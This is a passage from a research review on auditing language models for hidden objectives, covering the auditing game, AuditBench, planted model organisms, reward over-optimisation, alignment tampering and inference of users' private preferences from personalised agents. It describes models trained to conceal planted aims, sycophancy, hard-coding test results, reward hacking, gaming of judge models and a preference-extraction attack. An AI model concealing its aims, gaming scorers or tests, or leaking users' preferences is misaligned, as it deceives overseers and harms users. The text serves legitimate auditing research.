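Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, this time to break the model's internal activations into features. The researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features was also active on the fictional documents, which led him to the answer.

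Team 2 listed strange behaviours, such as movie recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. When it put several of these behaviours into one prompt, a similar feature was the eighth most active.

Team 3 wrote the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. One opening was a private note that began "I should remember not to mention", and some continuations named reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when another search found the documents, because the document writer had overused an invented name.

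Team 1's time of 90 minutes makes the task look easier than it was. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but split it after one member solved the game before most of the others had woken up, so the time is that of the fastest person in a larger group. In a trial before the game, another researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 had failed after nine hours.

The fastest solution also didn't require access to the model's internals. Marks and colleagues later entered Team 1's sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the fictional documents came 20th. Features were more useful when an investigator had only an example of the behaviour. A recipe containing chocolate could lead to the relevant feature, but searching for texts similar to the recipe usually failed. Two of the relevant features were also active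 at the start of more than 90% of the model's ordinary replies.

### What the team with only an API could establish

Team 4 identified less than 15% of the planted behaviours and found that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But the team could not tell why the model behaved as it did. The developer might have trained each odd behaviour directly, which would have left the model with separate habits and no common aim. The other teams could check this in their fine-tuning data, which contained no poems with the odd endings.

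API access was enough in principle to find the answer, because the model describes the Oxford study and lists the biases when someone asks about the study directly. Team 4 never thought of that question, and nothing in its data could have suggested it. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only sampled text from the model, so access to training data seems to have mattered more than access to weights. The comparison is weak evidence about how much the data helped, because the two teams had different members and one team was from outside Anthropic.

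### The open replication

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the game because the company did not release the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective and released the model with its training data. A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to show a particular problem, named after the animals that biologists study.

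The replication used the same documents but replaced the demonstrations and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation. For each prompt, the researchers sampled several answers and paired the two that followed the most biases with the two that followed the fewest. A second round of preference training taught the model to hide its objective. The model also acted on five held-out biases. A version fine-tuned only on high-scoring answers generalised less well, so the training method affects whether a model learns a general aim or a set of habits.

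The new model also revealed its biases less often. Marks and colleagues had found two ways around the original model's secrecy training. The model revealed its biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a plain text about "the assistant". In the replication, both methods worked before the secrecy training and almost never afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each method 100 times at each stage. That is enough to show that the second method had become much less effective, but a method that works 1.2% of the time would fail in all 100 samples about 30% of the time.

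Sheshadri and colleagues found one promising internal feature, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. The feature was active when the model acted on several of the biases and when it read the fictional documents. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor might not have recognised its meaning. The researchers did not run a blind game, and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

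### Many planted behaviours

Testing on one model can't show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. These include flattery, deference to mistaken users, hostility to AI regulation and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

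The auditor was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It received no special training, unlike the investigator agents that learn to write prompts for a given response. In each run, it chatted with a model, used one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers made 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
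|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else has begun, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

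The auditor needed the helper because it used the tools badly by itself. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask for continuations of plain text, it never did. Other tools distracted it. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those.

The auditor also failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

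The auditor's success depended as much on how researchers had planted a behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO. With the tool that continues plain text, it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, but in 58.0% overall, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the others. For the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

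Results also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the auditor identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it identified deference in 41 runs but did worse overall. General-purpose chat often failed to reveal deference even though the auditor knew that something was wrong. This matters because OpenAI's reviewers missed a similar tendency in GPT-4o.

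A run counts as successful if any one of the auditor's ten guesses is right, which is a generous standard. The other nine may be wrong, and the auditor doesn't have to say which guess it believes, so an investigator of an ordinary model would have to follow up all ten. A benchmark could measure this problem by including models with nothing planted in them and counting how often the auditor confidently reports a serious fault.

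A newer method may do better. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), a team of independent researchers describes sampling many texts from a model with a planted behaviour and ranking them by how much more probable they are under that model than under a trusted reference model. This is close to ranking texts by the log-ratio reward. The team reports that an auditor given the top-ranked texts found the planted behaviour in 73% of AuditBench runs on average, and in nearly all runs on document-trained models. The team was still preparing the paper with these results when it posted the comment.

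### Whether planted objectives resemble unplanned ones

The 73% may reflect the planted models more than the method, since the team attributes the success to leaked training data. Arcadia Alignment measured such leaks in smaller AuditBench models trained on documents. Of 18,584 texts, 15.2% mentioned the fictional company or model from the documents. In a sample of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. These figures imply that roughly 3% of all the texts revealed the hidden behaviour in a leak unrelated to the prompt. No document states a preference that a model learns from millions of rater judgements, so nothing comparable could leak.

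Planting an objective can also damage a model. Arcadia Alignment applied the method of *Utility Engineering* to several collections of planted models and found that almost all had less coherent preferences than the models they came from, which would make them poor test cases for methods that fit utilities to choices. Some AuditBench models also failed to reason in the usual format. One of the benchmark's creators replied that the team had deliberately trained those models without reasoning, and that the benchmark's main results come from the Llama versions. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic or humorous should be expected to score worse at following instructions.

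*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows in a controlled comparison how much the training method matters. The researchers trained three harmless quirks into small models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internal activations.

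One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its accuracy varied widely between models that behaved alike:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Preference pairs with the quirk, included in the normal preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitation of another model that had the quirk | 16.3% |

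The method in the second row most closely resembles how a preference arises by accident. The researchers repeated the developer's preference training after changing some of the data or adding to it, to imitate raters who happened to like Italian food. If this result holds for larger models, tests on models given separate training in one behaviour overestimate how easily an auditor can find an ordinary preference. Mixing unrelated data into the separate training did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find.

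The strongest results also came from comparing the planted model's activations with those of the model before planting. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many deployed models have no natural equivalent of that earlier model. A developer can compare a new model with its previous version, but the two will differ in many ways.

Unrealistic training can also make a quirk harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 released models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models had lost about 14% of their original MT-Bench score. Training them again with direct preference optimisation recovered much of the loss. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the quirk was easier to read from the activations of models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The training methods also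 differed in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that the loss of knowledge itself hid the quirk.

Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend mixing the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

Setting q = 1 keeps all of the planted behaviour and all of the damage, while q = 0 restores the original model. An intermediate value can keep most of the behaviour while restoring ordinary conversation. They used this method to plant more realistic faults, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman.

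Researchers also trained the models in the auditing game and AuditBench to conceal their behaviour, to prepare for future models that might hide their aims. Nobody trained GPT-4o to conceal its sycophancy or ChatGPT to conceal its habit of mentioning goblins. Both preferences were visible, and the difficulty was to recognise the sycophancy as a problem before launch and to trace the goblins to a reward signal. A success rate from AuditBench could therefore be too low for preferences that a model displays openly. It could also be too high for preferences that arise from scattered influences in the training data.

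Besides planting objectives, developers could test auditors on preferences that arose by accident and whose cause has since been established. OpenAI, for example, could give the goblin-prone model and its training records to auditors who haven't heard about the case, and see whether they trace the preference to the "Nerdy" reward signal. But these tests would cover only preferences that somebody noticed, so they would leave out the ones that are hardest to find.

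## Risks of recovering and using encoded preferences

An auditor who finds a real preference in a model can help a developer correct it, but the finding can also do harm. Someone who knows what a scorer rewards can raise scores without improving the answers, and similar methods can expose people's preferences. Even without an attacker, a model's bias can enter the data that trains it, and developers can rely too heavily on a description that only roughly matches the model's preferences.

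### Gaming a scorer

A scorer that judges most ordinary answers accurately may still overrate a few rare ones, and optimisation tends to find them. The following example has three kinds of answer, with frequencies and quality taken from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) and invented proxy scores.

| Answer | Share before training | True quality | Proxy score |
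|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49% | 9 | 6 |
| Careless | 49% | 6 | 4 |
| Showy | 2% | 4 | 8 |

Before training, the proxy score and true quality have a correlation of 0.75, so the scorer looks useful. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these averages:

| Beta | Share of showy answers | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8% | 5.7 | 7.9 |
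| 1 | 21% | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

With a beta of 2, training mainly replaces careless answers with careful ones, and average quality and the average proxy score both rise. With smaller betas, the showy answers dominate, and quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the raters' place. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which writes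 n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted numbers that differ between the methods. The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with a run up to 60,000.

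Simple random error in the scorer can't explain the decline in quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of quality on average, so average quality never falls as the score rises. For it to fall, the scorer's errors must be concentrated among high-scoring answers, as they are for the showy ones.

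A KL penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

More preference data allows more optimisation before quality declines, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By this rule, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 3,000 helps more than increasing them from 60,000 to 300,000.

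Aouad and colleagues' theory attributes this to the limited number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can at best identify the best of those, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows only this slowly. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they did not test the rule on human preferences.

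Over-optimisation also appears in actual training runs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, and the policy apologised persistently until training collapsed.

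*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, and that correcting for length did not eliminate it.

Someone can also game a scorer without training the model that answers. RLRE's preambles raised scores without noticeably improving the answers, and an automatic filter rarely caught the results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar case from a production system. A revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a single case from Wahi's earlier work, and the paper adds no new experiments with language models.

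The usual advice is to track the score against an independent measure of quality and investigate when the two diverge. This check has to use answers from the current policy. In the three-answer example, the correlation on the original answers stays at 0.75 however long training runs, but it is −0.97 on answers written with a beta of 0.5. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that production systems rarely have an independent measure that is both available during monitoring and reliable enough to serve as ground truth.

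### Biases that return through the training data

To train a reward model, developers usually ask raters to compare a model's own answers and record which is better, but not why. If the better answers happen to share an irrelevant feature, the raters' choices will also favour that feature, and the reward model can learn to reward it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, call this alignment tampering. It can happen even if the model doesn't intend anything or know that it is being trained.

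To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" in two ways. Some answers were accurate and safe and kept mentioning "AI", while the others were poor and never mentioned it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best (chosen) and worst (rejected) answers to each prompt became a training pair. In 41% of the pairs only the chosen answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. With twenty human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

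The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and tested it on 1,000 new prompts, each with two answers of similar content, one with the keyword and one without. The reward model scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of cases. The paper calls this the base reward model, but it was trained on the biased comparisons, so the result is not evidence that ordinary reward models favour the keyword. Four outside reward models preferred the version without it. GPT-4.1, the judge that labelled the training data, also preferred the version without it in 79.4% of similar pairs, so the reward model had learned the opposite of its judge's preference.

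Training then amplified the bias. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100% under both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, and the answers also improved. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share from 20% to 60%. Sampling with the four outside reward models raised it too, because the answers containing the keyword were better. Replacing the reward model with an unbiased one is therefore not enough to remove the bias while the policy still writes better answers when it includes the keyword.

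Hahm and colleagues tested that link directly. Best-of-n sampling did not increase the bias when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, but when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, their share rose from 11% to 33%. The biased data also had a smaller effect on models without that link, raising the share from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in another.

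The main experiment exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers made the keyword-free training answers urge users to do harmful things. They say it is an open question whether tampering arises in standard training. ChatGPT's goblin habit did return naturally through reused outputs, but a reward signal had favoured it first.

None of the remedies tested removed the bias without reducing quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but the policies trained on them won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model. With a third design, the policy won more than 90% of comparisons, but the keyword appeared in every answer. Collecting new comparisons after each round of training did not substantially reduce the bias until the fifth round, and quality also improved more slowly. A detector that looked for two separate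 clusters of answers was wrong about more than half of the prompts it flagged.

The experiments suggest a more direct remedy, which is to edit the data so that a suspect feature no longer correlates with answer quality. A developer could remove the feature from good answers, add it to poor ones and include the edited versions in the comparisons. Similar targeted retraining reduced some biases of reward models, and both methods require someone to identify the feature first.

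### Private preferences in personalised agents

A personalised agent keeps a record of its user's preferences, such as a summary or a list of numbers, and uses it when it answers. Because the record affects the agent's choices, outsiders who can't read it can still infer the user's preferences from those choices.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) considers what an outsider could infer about a user from an agent's choices. The outsider is someone the agent is meant to deal with, such as a service provider, who can make ordinary requests but can't access the user's account or the stored record. If the agent picks vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, the user may be vegetarian, or the restaurants may simply be good. If the agent also chooses vegetarian food for a catering order, the user is more likely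 to be vegetarian. The paper's method, UMPeek, chooses later requests to distinguish between the remaining explanations. It keeps a claim only if visible choices support it and none contradict it.

The researchers measure success by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of the method's claims that are correct with the share of the user's stored preferences that it recovers.

| Test | UMPeek | Best rival |
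|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks and three memory systems, up to 16 follow-up requests | 0.619 | 0.100 |
| Memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, up to three requests in total | 0.500 | 0.180 |

Most of the competing methods were designed for other attacks, such as extracting stored text, which partly explains the gap. Comparing UMPeek with a non-adaptive version of itself is more informative. On a balanced subset of the benchmarks, UMPeek scored 0.651 when it adapted its requests to earlier answers and 0.281 when it used a fixed sequence of about the same length.

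The test on commercial services was small and favourable to the attacker. It used synthetic user histories and 20 preferences per service, and the researchers had already confirmed that the service had stored each one. UMPeek recovered half of them, and about half of the preferences it inferred were wrong. On Google's service, the confidence intervals for UMPeek and competing methods overlapped. The results show that preferences can leak through choices, but they don't measure how often real users are exposed.

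The test on Amazon's service also shows that a method that predicts an agent's choices may still be poor at identifying the preferences behind them. A rival method predicted which option the agent would choose almost as well as UMPeek did, but UMPeek scored two and a half times as high at identifying the preference behind the choice.

Li and colleagues tested three defences. Two screen each response separately. With these defences, UMPeek still recovered about 65% and 90% as much after 16 follow-up requests as it did with no defence. The third compares each choice with the one the agent would make without personalisation, and withholds choices that reveal too much. It reduced the average F1 to 0.187 in the defence test, but made the agent less useful. No setting they tried both prevented recovery and kept the agent's full performance. Some conflict between these goals is unavoidable, because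 a choice that fits the user's preferences is also evidence of them.

### Treating a description as a specification

A recovered rubric or utility table can look identical to a developer's specification, but it summarises observed choices rather than what the developer intends. A rubric that matches a reward model on 76% of pairs contradicts it on about one pair in four, and readers can't tell from the wording which pairs those are.

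The errors matter more if a developer uses the rubric to train another model. Training will then favour answers that the rubric overrates, even if such answers were too rare to affect its accuracy. Evidence is mixed on how well held-out accuracy predicts performance under optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work on reward models that reason before scoring. These models consistently did better than others on validation tests, yet their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train a policy.

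A utility table can mislead in a similar way if readers treat its exchange rates between lives in different countries as the model's policy, because the measurements don't establish that those rates are stable.

The other common mistake is to treat one group's tastes as everyone's. Sodhi's two rubrics, one for user-like raters and one for experts, give accuracy different weights. A judge model is also an imperfect substitute for people. In the human survey by Hahm and colleagues, GPT-4.1's first choice matched the person's 54% of the time.

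An overall accuracy figure can hide such differences. Suppose that 80% of the raters in a test set prefer brief answers and 20% prefer detailed ones, and that a rubric favouring brevity matches 90% of the first group's choices and 10% of the second's. Its overall accuracy is 74%, which looks respectable, but reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal that it fails the second. Anyone publishing a rubric should also state which raters and model version it describes, and include any rival rubric that fits about as well. These practices require little effort, but they only help readers who take the qualifications seriously.

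### Which safeguards researchers have tested

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. If each of three judges independently accepts a bad answer 30% of the time, a majority accepts it about 22% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30%. RLRE's answers gained points from three judges not used in its training, so a panel of those three would also have given them higher scores. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation. In the tampering experiment, however, a model made by averaging the weights of several reward models, all trained on the same biased data, preferred the keyword in 96.8% of pairs, more often than the single reward model did.

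Fresh human ratings can detect gaming, as the expert ratings in the RLRE study show, but the evidence that they prevent it is weaker. The survey reports that retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last. New ratings also can't correct a bias tied to quality, since people in the tampering study had good reasons to favour the biased answers.

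**Verifiable answers.** Checking final answers by program exposed the problem in both RLRE and the legal-reasoning model. The verdict has to come from the program, because RLRE's judge was still misled when given the reference solutions. In one study, having a judge commit to its own solution before grading also worked well. However, Alazraki and colleagues could check final answers only for the maths and reasoning questions, a quarter of their benchmark, and essays or advice have no answer key. A model can also game a program that tests only some of the requirements.

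Alazraki and colleagues did not release their trained prompt generators, to discourage misuse, but they published the algorithm and settings and used public training data. This keeps a ready-made tool from casual users while letting other researchers study the weakness. It is only a modest barrier to anyone willing to train a generator, since training one takes little compute. It also makes the results harder to check, because researchers have to train a generator before they can test one. The paper does not test how much withholding the generators would delay a determined attacker.
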